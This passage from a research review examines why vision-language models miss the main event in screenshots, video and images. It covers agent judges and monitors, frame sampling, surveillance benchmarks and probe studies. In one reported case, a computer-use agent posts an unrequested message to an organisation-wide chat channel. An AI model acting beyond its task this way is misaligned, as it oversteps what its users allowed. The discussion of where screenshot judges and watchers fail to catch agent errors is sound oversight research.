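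BJudge also made mistakes about small details. In eight of its 12 confirmed errors, the narrative misdescribed what had happened on screen. In one example from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the model missed the minus sign on a number. They report that enlarging the image made little difference to such errors. Missing a minus sign can change what a spreadsheet means, though few people would call the sign salient.

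In the other four errors, an agent edited a file by running code, failed to recognise that the work was done, and then overwrote the file by hand through the application. These attempts produced long narratives full of visible activity. BJudge preferred them to attempts in which the code did everything in one step and left little to narrate.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs that failed even though every screenshot looked correct. In one, the agent typed the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closed the window before saving the file. In another, the image editor showed the finished picture, but the agent had not exported it to the file the user asked for. In the third, the agent added a browser bookmark that did not persist. The one similar case in *CUARewardBench* was a successful run that the judge rejected. The agent compressed an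 image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size.

Screenshots are more likely to lack evidence when agents work through the command line. Hu and colleagues report that leading agents tend to use the command line when they can, and then produce few or no screenshots. When their judge also read terminal output and records of the agent's actions, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on a set of desktop tasks, compared with 45.1% in the official results. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the added evidence, because the 85.0% counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the official figure uses a different measure.

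One of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe cannot be classified. In the recorded run, the agent completed a project-management task but also posted an unrequested update to an organisation-wide chat channel. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and Claude Opus 4.7 passed it. Most people summarising the run would mention a message to all staff, so leaving it out would be close to a gist failure. But Claude may have read the channel's name and judged the message acceptable, or it may never have opened that screenshot.

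### A judge that can open the files

If the evidence is not on screen, a judge has to look elsewhere. Suh and colleagues built a system that turns repetitive computer tasks into reusable programs, and they needed a way to tell whether each program had worked. They combined one judge that inspects the computer with another that works through the screenshots:

1. A model reads the instruction and decides whether anything stored on the computer could show that the task succeeded. If not, the system skips the next two steps.
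2. The first judge breaks the goal into conditions, such as a particular total in a spreadsheet and a saved copy in a particular folder.
3. It checks each condition with commands that can read but not change anything. It can list folders, read files and query an application's database, with a limit of 30 tool calls and five minutes. It then returns success, failure or no verdict.
4. At the same time, other models each describe the difference between two consecutive screenshots. They receive neither the task nor the purpose of the step, because a model that knows the agent meant to save a file may report that the file was saved.
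5. A further model compares those descriptions with the task and the program, gives its own verdict, and names the first step that went wrong.
6. The run passes if both judges pass it, or if the screenshot judge passes it and the system skipped the file check. If the file judge returns no verdict, the run fails.

A human annotator reviewed 19 runs that the file judge had rejected and agreed that 16 were failures. In ten of these, the failure became visible on screen, and the screenshot judge identified the right step, or one close to it, in nine. In the other six, the failure occurred entirely inside a script, and the screenshot judge identified the wrong step every time. File access therefore exposed failures that a model could not have found by reading the screenshots more accurately. The sample probably understates how common such failures are, because the researchers excluded those caused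 by missing software, which were the most frequent kind and never appeared in the screenshots.

The review included only runs that the file judge had rejected, so it cannot measure how many failures the judge missed. Files can also mislead a judge. In two of the three false alarms, the judge had read outdated values from a saved file and rejected a run in which the annotator considered the task complete.

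In a larger comparison with the benchmarks' own scripts, the two judges together rejected 69% to 94% of unreliable programs but accepted only 11% to 40% of reliable ones. They were strict partly because a program had to pass five judged runs in a row. If each verdict were independent, judges that passed 83% of good runs would accept only about 39% of good programs. Suh and colleagues could tolerate that many false alarms because rejecting a good program only meant spending more time and money revising it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the file checks from the effect of the screenshot judge.

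### A watcher that asks fixed questions

A judge usually rules on a run after it has finished. A watcher looks at the screen while the agent is working. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, built one called NightWatch to deal with screens that change between the moment an agent takes a screenshot and the moment it acts. It uses a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and a fixed list of 16 questions that mention no particular application or task. It asks some of them at each of three points:

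1. While the agent is deciding what to do, the watcher checks significant changes on screen. Has a dialog, an error or a different page appeared? If so, the software cancels the agent's reasoning and restarts it from the current screen.
2. Just before the action, the watcher checks whether the target is still there and whether anything covers it. If the target has gone, the software discards the action.
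3. After the action, the watcher checks whether the screen is still loading or has settled. Once it has settled, the agent gets its next screenshot.

The small model only estimates the probability of each answer. Fixed thresholds then determine whether the software steps in.

On 100 OSWorld tasks with a large model as the agent, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the agent's reasoning by 33%, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. Total time fell by only 8% because reasoning took up most of it. The share of steps in which the agent acted on an outdated screen fell from 17.4% to 8.3%. Task success was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. On 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks, which could also be due to chance.

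NightWatch saves time and prevents some misplaced clicks, but it does not judge the agent's results. On 11 OSWorld tasks, the agent failed every time with or without NightWatch, mostly because it ended the task itself with an incorrect result.

The watcher's questions are still relevant to gist failure, because models given a narrow instruction often leave out conspicuous things that they could report if asked, and this watcher is always asked about errors. That question covers events like the failed payment on the order form, but not an order sent to the wrong address with no error message. Su, Shao and colleagues measured the benefit in time and task success, so their results don't show how often the watcher would overlook a failure notice.

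Other systems check the agent's proposed action in more depth before it happens. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a critic model to examine the screenshot with a marker where the agent is about to click. The critic identifies what is under the marker, predicts what the click will do, and either approves the action or explains what is wrong with it. It also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. With the critic, average success across web, phone and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 31.0% to 38.3% for a Qwen model.

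An older critic lowered Gemini's average to 36.1%. Lee and colleagues argue that earlier critics relied too heavily on the agent's description of what it meant to do, so they approved badly aimed clicks when the plan was sensible. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues removed the description from 30% of their critic's training examples. For a similar reason, Suh and colleagues did not give their screenshot models the purpose of each step.

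Suh and colleagues measured how many bad actions a check lets through, which task success does not show. They tested a simpler check, in which a model answers yes or no to whether the next action should go ahead. They ran working programs from unexpected starting states, which produced 24 actions that the check should have blocked. One Qwen model let 17 of them through and wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of good runs. Another let only 6 through but wrongly interrupted 9.4% to 25.0% of good runs, depending on the benchmark and the model behind the program.

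## How often do models miss the main event in video?

Vision-language models from 2025 and early 2026 often miss events in video, and in some tests they miss nearly all of them. The available studies measure how often a model flags an abnormal clip, names what a police officer did, or correctly answers a question about a brief movement. They do not check whether the model described the rest of the clip correctly, so they do not give a gist-failure rate.

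A model can miss an event in two ways. In a sampling miss, the software passes the model only some of the video's frames, and none of them shows the event. In a reporting miss, the frames show the event, but the model leaves it out or gets it wrong. A better model would make fewer reporting misses, but it could only guess at an event that fell between the sampled frames.

### Events that fall between frames

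Suppose an event lasts *d* seconds and the software takes one frame every *s* seconds. If *d* is at least as long as *s*, at least one frame will fall within the event. If *d* is shorter and the event happens at a random time, the chance of a sampling miss is

$$P(\text{sampling miss}) = 1 - \frac{d}{s}$$

With one frame every ten seconds, a two-second event has an 80% chance of falling between frames.

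Many systems limit the number of frames they take from a video, so the gaps between frames grow with the video's length. If the software spreads 64 frames evenly over a one-minute clip, it takes about one a second. Over an hour of footage, it takes one about every 56 seconds, and a ten-second fight has an 82% chance of falling between frames.

One frame may not be enough to show a movement. At one frame a second, a fall that lasts a second and a half always appears in at least one frame, but it appears in two only half the time. In a single frame, someone halfway to the ground may look like they are crouching. But many events leave traces. If the person stays on the ground for a minute, later frames will show that something happened, even if none shows the fall.

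In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how much sampled frames show. Their benchmark has 1,000 videos, mostly under 20 seconds long, each with a question that depends on a brief event. In 300 of the videos, they timed the 609 events that a viewer would need to see. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and the formula gives a 46% chance of missing an event that long at one frame a second. Two annotators examined the frames that five models received at that rate and found that 56% to 58% of the events were missing or not clear enough. The formula understates the problem partly because a frame can fall within an event without showing what matters about it, such as the direction of a movement. At eight frames a second, the frames showed 90% to 97% of the events.

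### Events in the frames that models still miss

Better sampling did not solve the problem. The annotators judged that, at eight frames a second, four openly available models had enough evidence to answer between 278 and 291 of the 300 questions. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

The results for GPT-5.4 at one frame a second show both kinds of miss:

| Evidence in the frames | Questions | Answered correctly |
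|---|---|---|
| Enough to answer | 65 | 38.5% |
| Incomplete | 110 | 11.8% |
| None | 125 | 23.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave 233 wrong answers, and in 193 of those cases the frames lacked some or all of the necessary evidence. Supplying the missing evidence would probably not have corrected most of these answers, since the model was usually wrong even when it had enough evidence. It also answered 29 questions correctly without any of the necessary evidence, presumably by guessing or using the surrounding context, so a correct answer does not prove that the model saw the event.

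Seed-2.0-Pro, the best of 34 models, answered 39.6% of all the benchmark's questions correctly. People who watched a sample of the videos answered 84% correctly. The gap was wider for screen recordings, at 34% for the model and 83% for people. This matters for monitoring computer-using agents, because an error message may appear and vanish between two screenshots.

These scores measure brief details more than gist. Nearly half of the questions ask for a count, and Liu and colleagues excluded questions that someone could answer from the video's overall topic. A model could correctly describe a volleyball match but fail because it miscounted the touches. The scoring is also strict, since a multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option in every order in which the options appear. None of the 34 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

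### When the order of the frames is the event

The gist of a video can depend on the order in which things happen. Suppose a doorbell camera provides three frames:

1. A parcel lies on the doorstep.
2. A person bends over with both hands on the parcel.
3. The doorstep is empty.

Suppose three frames show someone stealing a parcel from a front door. In reverse order, the same frames show a delivery. A model could describe each frame correctly and then summarise the clip as "a courier handles a parcel at the front door", which would be a gist failure. No single frame distinguishes the theft from the delivery, so the order of the frames is global structure that extends over time instead of space.

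Some monitoring systems make this mistake more likely by describing frames separately. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) describes one such method, LAVAD, which captions frames and then uses a language model to combine the captions. Even if the captions stay in order, the combined description will miss the theft if the last caption mentions a blue door and a doormat but not that the parcel is gone. A model could easily leave that out, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that models often fail to notice missing objects.

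Liu and colleagues shuffled video frames to test whether models use their order. Overall accuracy fell from 27.3% to 19.4% for a Qwen model, from 24.4% to 19.2% for a Gemma model and from 17.8% to 15.4% for an InternVL model. The Qwen model's accuracy on counting questions fell by about half, from 21.4% to 11.0%. Shuffling made almost no difference on questions about whether something had happened, which makes sense because one clear frame can be enough to answer them.

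The models therefore use order to some extent. The test does not show how often they would confuse a theft with a delivery, because few of its questions require telling apart two opposite stories that share the same frames. Playing clips like the doorstep example forwards and backwards would test this more directly.

### Abnormal events on security cameras

Surveillance tests come closer to measuring whether models miss the main event, because the abnormal act is usually what an operator would want to know about. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, cut footage from the ShanghaiTech and CHAD collections into clips of one to three seconds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, to label each clip 1 if it showed abnormal human behaviour and 0 if it didn't. They wrote 13 versions of the prompt and tested each with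 and without a list of the types of anomaly in the collection, such as fighting or theft.

These are the results for the prompt and clip length that worked best on each collection:

| Footage | Prompt lists the types of anomaly | Miss rate | Share of flagged clips that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | No | 95.5% | 100% |
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | Yes | 46.7% | 81.2% |
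| CHAD, 2-second clips | No | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | Yes | 66.4% | 90.2% |

Without the list, the model missed at least 82% of abnormal clips with every prompt. The list helped a great deal, but the rest of the wording also mattered. With one of the longer prompts, the model still missed 91% of the abnormal three-second clips from ShanghaiTech even when the list was included.

The last column is precision, which is different from a false-alarm rate. For every 1,000 abnormal ShanghaiTech clips, the best prompt flagged 533, along with about 124 normal clips. The false-alarm rate would be 12.4% if there were 1,000 normal clips, but 1.2% if there were 10,000.

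Yao and colleagues conclude that the model missed events mainly because it had not been told what to look for, since it flagged many more of the same clips when given the list. That is reasonable, because most of the additional alarms were correct. But some of the original misses may reflect a disagreement about what counts as abnormal. The researchers note that running is normal in a park but may be suspicious in a restricted area. A model that sees two seconds of footage has little basis for deciding which applies, unless the list covers that danger.

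Frame sampling may also have contributed. Yao and colleagues chose Gemini because it accepts video directly, but its video interface still samples frames, and Liu and colleagues set it to one frame per second in their main test. At that rate, the model would receive about one frame from a one-second clip.

Because the model answers with a single digit, we can't tell whether it understood the rest of the scene. The basic prompt in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) has the same limitation, because it also asks only for a 1 or a 0.

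Written descriptions are more informative. In an example from *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* (2026), an older model, Video-ChatGPT, described a clip of an abnormal event without identifying any unusual behaviour. This resembles a gist failure, but the older models in that study also got details wrong. For example, Video-ChatGPT reported that a man was holding a stick when he was not.

### Collisions and police encounters

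Few studies give miss rates for separate types of event. *VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for dashcam clips of four to six seconds. Models had to label each clip as normal driving, a near-collision or a collision, and the test set had 66 clips of each. Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained to reason about the physical world, missed every collision. It labelled almost every clip normal, and its overall accuracy was 35%, close to the 33% it would have scored by labelling them all normal.

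A collision is the main event of a dashcam clip, so this is the clearest example of models missing what matters most. Both kinds of miss may have played a part, because the critical moment was often visible for less than half a second. After Bhat and colleagues trained the model on dashcam footage, its accuracy rose to 77%, and its F1 score for collisions rose from 0 to 0.69. They also found that a rate of 30 frames a second was essential. The original result shows the risk of using a small general model without special training, but it is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

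Police bodycam footage is harder for models because it is shaky and often dark. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes EgoPolice, a benchmark with 185 hours of public footage from the United States. Students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The best of 12 models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, correctly identified what was happening in about 77% of one-minute clips, and the worst did so in 11%. Handcuffing someone or drawing a gun would usually be part of the gist of an encounter. The 77% figure does not separate missed actions from invented ones.

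In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested newer models on 27 British recordings totaling 118 minutes. For each recording, the models had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing and Taser use, and give their times. GPT-5 then tidied the labels without seeing the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 60.6, and 14.2% of the events it reported were not adequately supported by the recording. Mustafa and Husain's own system, which combined several models, did slightly better, with an F1 score of 63.1 and 13.6% of events not adequately supported.

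An F1 score of about 61 could mean a miss rate anywhere from zero to 57%, depending on how many of the reported events were wrong. An event also counts as missed if the model gave it the wrong label or time. The researchers required the reported and actual intervals to overlap by at least 30% of the total time they covered together, so a model that noticed a two-second Taser discharge but reported it five seconds late would get no credit.

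Gemini's score fell from 64.8 on recordings shorter than two minutes to 52.1 on those longer than five minutes. There were only eight short recordings and seven long ones, so other differences between the two groups could explain much of the drop. News outlets had published most of the footage, so dramatic incidents are more common in the set than in ordinary police work.

### A gorilla test for video models

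In all these tests, the instruction directs the model to the event or to anything abnormal. No one appears to have published a version of the gorilla experiment for video models, in which the model would count something while an unexpected event took place. The nearest test, Shin's rib-counting experiment, used still images.

A video version would first need to rule out the possibility that the sampled frames left out the gorilla. A gorilla on screen for five seconds, as in the original video, would appear in about five frames at one frame a second, but sampling one frame every ten seconds would miss it half the time. The researchers would also need new footage, since a model may have learned about the famous video from the internet, and would have to repeat the test with an open instruction, as Shin did.

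Counting passes may be too hard for current models. Counting was Seed-2.0-Pro's weakest task in *Moment-Video*, with 31% of answers correct. If a model failed both to count the passes and to mention the gorilla, the result would not show that careful attention to counting had caused the omission.

### Broad and fine questions about longer videos

A benchmark that scored the overall event and the details of each long video separately would give the most direct estimate of the gist-failure rate. *MESH* (2025) partly does this by reporting separate results for coarse and fine questions. LLaVA-Video-72B correctly answered 95% of the coarse multiple-choice questions and 70% of the fine ones for short videos, and 93% and 67% for long videos.

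Length made little difference, but the model did much better on the coarse questions, which might suggest that gist failure is not the dominant problem. However, a coarse question is not necessarily about the main event, and two averages do not show whether the same videos caused both kinds of error.

*VidOmni-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the incorrect sentences in a written account of a video. Working from the pictures alone, video-SALMONN 2+ 72B scored 74% on Video-MME, a widely used set of questions about videos, but found only 5.4% of the incorrect sentences. A good score on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can check another model's account of a recording. The mistakes are often fine-grained, so this result also points to trouble with details and does not show that the model misunderstood the videos as a whole.

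### Models that watch real cameras

Vision-language models already describe footage from people's homes. According to Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini*, the company's Nest cameras used to recognise only a few things, such as motion, people and packages. Gemini can now replace a label like "animal detected" with a description of a dog digging in the garden. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains that the descriptions cover recorded camera events and can include some sounds, such as barking. These examples come from the seller and show the product working, so they don't show how often it misses the main event.

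Before an event can appear in such a description, the camera must record it. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, software on the camera then picks out keyframes and sends them to Google's servers, which use them together with the recording for features such as the descriptions. Choosing frames by relevance can help, but it can also discard the moment that matters. When Liu and colleagues used a program to pick 64 frames that seemed relevant to each question, those frames covered 567 of the 609 necessary events, compared with 582 for evenly spaced frames.

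In October 2025, an AI surveillance camera in Baltimore mistook a bag of Doritos in a 17-year-old's pocket for a gun, and police handcuffed him, according to Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026). The camera used a gun-detection system, which searches for a particular kind of object and does not describe the scene, so its false detection is not evidence about vision-language models.

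Police forces are also developing tools that use models to describe footage. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training and review built with the police department in Rochester, New York. A model processes body-camera video and sound in 30-second windows and stores its output in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, a second program searches the database for relevant windows, and the model must examine each one again before the program can cite it. This second look can catch events the model reported wrongly, but it is less useful for omissions. If the model left a struggle out of the database the first time, a search for struggles may never return that window.

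## Where in the model does the global content get lost?

Researchers have not found a single stage at which vision-language models lose global content. In the open models they have examined, the vision encoder usually keeps enough information to name and count objects, but the language model fails to use some of it. There is less evidence about global structure, and some of it suggests that the encoder loses this structure. Most of this work covers small or older models because it requires access to internal vectors, which companies do not release for models like GPT and Gemini.

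### Resizing and cutting into patches

With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 1,022 by 756 pixels has 3,942 patches, while an image of 112 by 84 pixels has 48. The model therefore has far fewer pieces to combine to read a word that stretches across the smaller image. This may be why shrinking the HC-Bench pictures exposed the hidden words. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to long runs of repeated visual tokens in the full-size versions.

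Shrinking an image can also destroy global structure. CLIP is a widely used encoder trained to match images with their captions. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that resizes the whole photo to 224 pixels square and divides it into 256 patches. A vertical line two pixels wide in a screenshot 1,022 pixels wide would shrink to less than half a pixel, and might fade or break. The red banner on the order form would still be visible as a strip of colour, but its words might be illegible.

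But resolution does not explain every failure. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow a spiral line and name the eight coloured dots along it in order. GPT-5.4 got 94.7% of the sequences right when the spiral's turns were far apart but 20.3% when they were close together. People scored 98.6% on the tight spirals. No patch contained more than one dot, and doubling the resolution made little difference.

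### How a linear probe works

To find out whether information survives a given stage, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal vectors. Suppose someone has 1,000 screenshots of order forms, half of them with a failed payment. They run each screenshot through the encoder, average the patch vectors into a single vector *h*, and fit

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

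where *p* is the estimated probability that the payment failed, *w* is a list of weights, *c* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only *w* and *c* change during training, while the encoder stays frozen. If the probe then correctly classifies screenshots it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about the payment.

A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it, as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) points out. A failed probe is also ambiguous. According to *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), the encoder may have kept the information in individual patch vectors, and the averaging may have discarded it. A banner one patch high would fill 73 of the 3,942 patches in the larger image, so it would contribute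 less than 2% of the average.

### The dispute over the encoder

One view is that the global content gets lost in the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 150 pairs of images that CLIP confuses, with questions about the details it overlooks, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. If an encoder produces nearly the same vectors for two different images, the language model has little information for telling them apart.

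Zhou and colleagues extend this argument to global structure. They suggest that encoders trained on captions may discard structure that captions rarely mention. But they ran no probes, so a failure in the language model would explain the chance-level scores on *TopoPerception* equally well.

The opposing view rests on probes. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained them on vectors from the encoder and from the projection, then compared them with the model's written answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in per cent correct:

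| Task | Encoder probe | Probe after projection | Written answer | Language model without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 8.7 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 11.6 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 | 7.7 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | Not reported |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 25.6 |

Guessing would score about 7% on the first three tasks and 25% on the last two. For dog breeds, the encoder kept most of the necessary information and the projection lost little of it, but only a fifth of the written answers were correct. Chandhok and colleagues blame the stage of training that joins the projection to the language model, where only 0.17% of the examples were about dog breeds.

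The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the exact task. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained a probe on the language model's output vectors, and it scored only 25.9% on dog breeds. A larger language model helped somewhat. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, the share of correct written answers on dog breeds rose from 31% to 49% as the model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, still well below the encoder probe's 91%.

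The spatial task shows the opposite pattern, and Chandhok and colleagues conclude that here the encoder does lose the information. Their results cast doubt on this. The written answers were 13 points more accurate than the encoder probe. The language model receives the image only through the encoder's vectors and did no better than guessing without the image, so the averaged probe must have missed information that was in the vectors. *Sophon* (2026) supports this interpretation. On its own spatial tests, probes of three frozen encoders, including CLIP, identified direction about 85% of the time, mostly from the encoders' middle layers.

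In an earlier study, *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) also attributed the failure to the language model. They introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks, and ran probes on two of them, deciding whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross. In two small open models, the probes were at least 99.47% accurate both before and after the projection, while the models' own answers were 33% to 84% accurate.

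### Does this extend to global structure?

These probe results cover mostly local properties. One small region can show whether two circles overlap, and a dog's head may be enough to identify its breed. Naming everyday objects comes closest to giving the gist of a photograph, and LLaVA-1.5 lost only about 7 percentage points between the encoder probe and the written answer on that task. This result fits the evidence that models seldom miss the gist of ordinary photographs, but it provides little evidence about connections or enclosure.

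There is some direct evidence that encoders keep information about enclosure. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to separate a shape from the background surrounding it. The probes, trained on natural images, were 96% to 99% accurate on the leading encoders, including CLIP. But a single solid shape is much simpler than the random trees in *TopoPerception*.

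Hong and colleagues ran the most relevant probes on connections, using Qwen3-VL-8B. They took the encoder's vector for the patch containing one dot on a line and tried to predict the colour of that dot and of the next one along:

| Other lines nearby | Colour of current dot | Colour of next dot | Full model traces the line correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57.0% | 100% |
| One | 100% | 48.4% | 98% |
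| Two | 100% | 36.6% | 28% |

Nearby lines weakened the encoder's information about what was connected to what, but left the local colour intact. Larger encoders made little difference. These results are the best evidence that part of the loss happens in the encoder, but they do not show that the information was gone from the encoder's output. With no other lines nearby, the model traced every line correctly even though the probe found the next colour only 57% of the time. The probe read a single patch, whereas the language model could combine information from all the patches.

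Some global information may also be lost between the encoder's layers. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) found that sensitivity to global structure declines slightly in the last few layers of both CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 is trained without captions, so caption training cannot be the only cause. A language model that receives only the last layer's vectors would get slightly less global information than earlier layers held.

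### Where the language model stores global information

Once the visual tokens reach the language model, much of the high-level information moves into the query tokens, the vectors for the words of the instruction. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) showed this in InternVL2-76B, an open model, by blocking attention between different parts of its input. The researchers gave the model 80 everyday photographs and the instruction "describe the image".

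First, they stopped the words of the answer from drawing directly on the visual tokens, so visual information could reach the answer only through the query tokens. The model still described the most prominent objects and some of their spatial relations. Its lists of objects matched those in its normal descriptions with an average F1 score of 0.4. When the researchers instead stopped the query tokens from drawing on the visual tokens, the score fell to zero, even though the words of the answer could still draw on the visual tokens directly.

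Most of the transfer happened in the middle layers, which make up about a quarter of all the layers. Fine details came straight from the visual tokens for the relevant part of the image. A model therefore seems to use partly separate routes for broad content and details, which suggests one way a gist failure could occur. If the summary in the query tokens were wrong but the direct route worked, the answer could combine accurate details with a mistaken account of the scene.

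Kaduri and colleagues did not test this, and their F1 score measures objects rather than gist. In one of their examples, the normal description places an elderly man in a kitchen, while the altered one keeps his hat and glasses but places him outdoors in front of a building. The high-level information in the query tokens can evidently include the right objects without the right setting.

Later work is consistent with this account but does not repeat the experiment. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on internal vectors from four open models, taken before the models began to answer factual questions about pictures of landmarks, celebrities, animals and plants. Vectors at the end of the image best predicted whether the model would recognise the subject, while those at the end of the instruction better predicted whether it would then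 answer correctly.

### Seeing, knowing and choosing what to say

Vo and colleagues also devised a way to find the cause of a wrong answer without looking inside the model:

1. They ask whether the picture shows the correct subject, and separately whether it shows each of three wrong ones. The model passes only if it answers all four questions correctly.
2. If the model passes but gets the factual question wrong, they repeat the question with the subject's name in it.
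3. If naming the subject helps, the model had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. If not, they conclude that it lacked the fact.

For example, one model failed to recognise a palace. It placed the building in Beijing and then, when asked whether it was Mukden Palace, identified it as the Forbidden City. Another model recognised a moth but gave the wrong native region.

To study poor images, the researchers gradually added blur, noise and compression to pictures until a model stopped recognising the subject. They used the probes to predict the cause of each failure and choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying the missing fact. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the researchers created the poor images themselves.

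A test for gist would follow an open description with a direct question about the overall state, much as Murlidaran and Eckstein did for objects. If the model correctly answered that the payment had failed, and rejected false alternatives, the error would lie in selecting what to include in the description.

In the standard design, the instruction does not change the visual tokens, which helps locate omissions caused by narrow instructions. If a model reports a star on a chest X-ray in a full description but not while counting ribs, as in Shin's experiment, the information about the star must have been lost after the projection. This would not hold if the encoder also received the instruction. Kaduri and colleagues tested only a request for a description, so it is not known whether the query tokens for "How many pairs of ribs are there?" would store the same summary of the image.

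### Do models answer from expectation?

A language prior is an expectation that a model learned from text, such as that a man pictured with a chair is probably sitting on it. A prior could cause a gist failure if it led a model to treat an order form with an address and a total as a completed purchase.

Priors do not explain most of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers, because the language model scored close to chance without the image. That test does not show whether priors cause wrong answers when the image is present, but there is other evidence that they do. In BlindTest, Gemini 1.5 Pro counted five overlapping circles correctly every time. When there were more than five and it miscounted, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the five rings of the Olympic logo. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) similarly found that many models gave the same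 answer about a visual illusion even after the picture was changed to make that answer wrong.

Degrading an image can reveal how much a model relies on it, but a small drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model hardly uses the image, because the objects may still be recognisable. When Chandhok and colleagues added noise, blur or snow to photographs, LLaVA-1.5's written answers became only 2.8 points less accurate. The encoder probe still scored 90.8%, so most of the objects remained recognisable.

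LLaVA-1.5 named 68% of objects in the original photographs, 42% when a silhouette replaced the object, and 21% when the background was also blank. The background therefore helped the model identify objects whose details were hidden. Relying on it is useful in typical scenes but can mislead the model in unusual ones.

Text supplied with the image can have a similar effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six models images and text that contradicted each other. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. In many answers, they copied the text.

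### Does reasoning draw attention away from the image?

As a model reasons in words, it may attend more to what it has already written and less to the image. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, found this shift in open reasoning models, which also became less likely to recheck the image as their reasoning went on. Across the study's non-reasoning models, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered average performance by 4.8% on counting and 4.6% on locating objects, but raised it by 6.1% on mathematical problems.

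The shift in attention may not have lowered the scores. If the query tokens already contain a summary of the image, a model could attend less to the visual tokens without losing the gist. Reasoning can also recover information that a quick answer misses. In the study by Hong and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, though most other models gained little. If GPT-5.4 worked from the same encoded image with and without reasoning, the encoder must have kept much of the information that the quick answers lacked.

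The way GPT-5.4 reached those answers was less reassuring. On loose spirals, it listed the dots in order along the line. On tight ones, it divided the spiral into rings and tried to work out how they joined, using nearly seven times as many tokens. Joining rings can give the right sequence, so a correct answer on a tight spiral doesn't show that the model followed the line.

### Do training captions favour the wrong content?

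Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn "to 'see' more like a describer" because their training rewards them for mentioning what people usually mention. Captions that favour large, central objects could also help explain the size bias in models' descriptions of photographs.

The content of the training data may matter, though the evidence is indirect. Chandhok and colleagues report that about 35% of the examples used to train LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions involved spatial relations, compared with about 26% for LLaVA-NEXT. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63% of the spatial questions correctly and LLaVA-NEXT 38%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the data may not be the cause.

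Captions are unlikely to cause gist failures in general, because a typical caption states the main subject or event. Training on captions should help a model recognize a photograph of a wedding, but do little to help it interpret a diagram in which one line goes to the wrong device. It might also fail to teach a model that a small object can change the meaning of a scene. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same images, one with captions that mention such objects and one with captions that omit them.

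### An experiment to separate the two accounts

No published study appears to have probed the image encoders of vision-language models for topological class. The closest study, *FILTR* (2026), probed encoders for three-dimensional shapes made of points. The probes predicted the number of separate pieces or holes in a shape poorly, but those encoders do not process ordinary images.

The missing experiment could use *TopoPerception*'s three classes of image and an open vision-language model:

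1. Generate thousands of images at several levels of difficulty, and keep closely related ones together when dividing them into training and test sets.
2. Run the images through the frozen encoder and save the patch vectors from the middle layers, the last layer and the projection.
3. Train one probe on the average of the patch vectors and another that learns which patches to emphasise before combining them.
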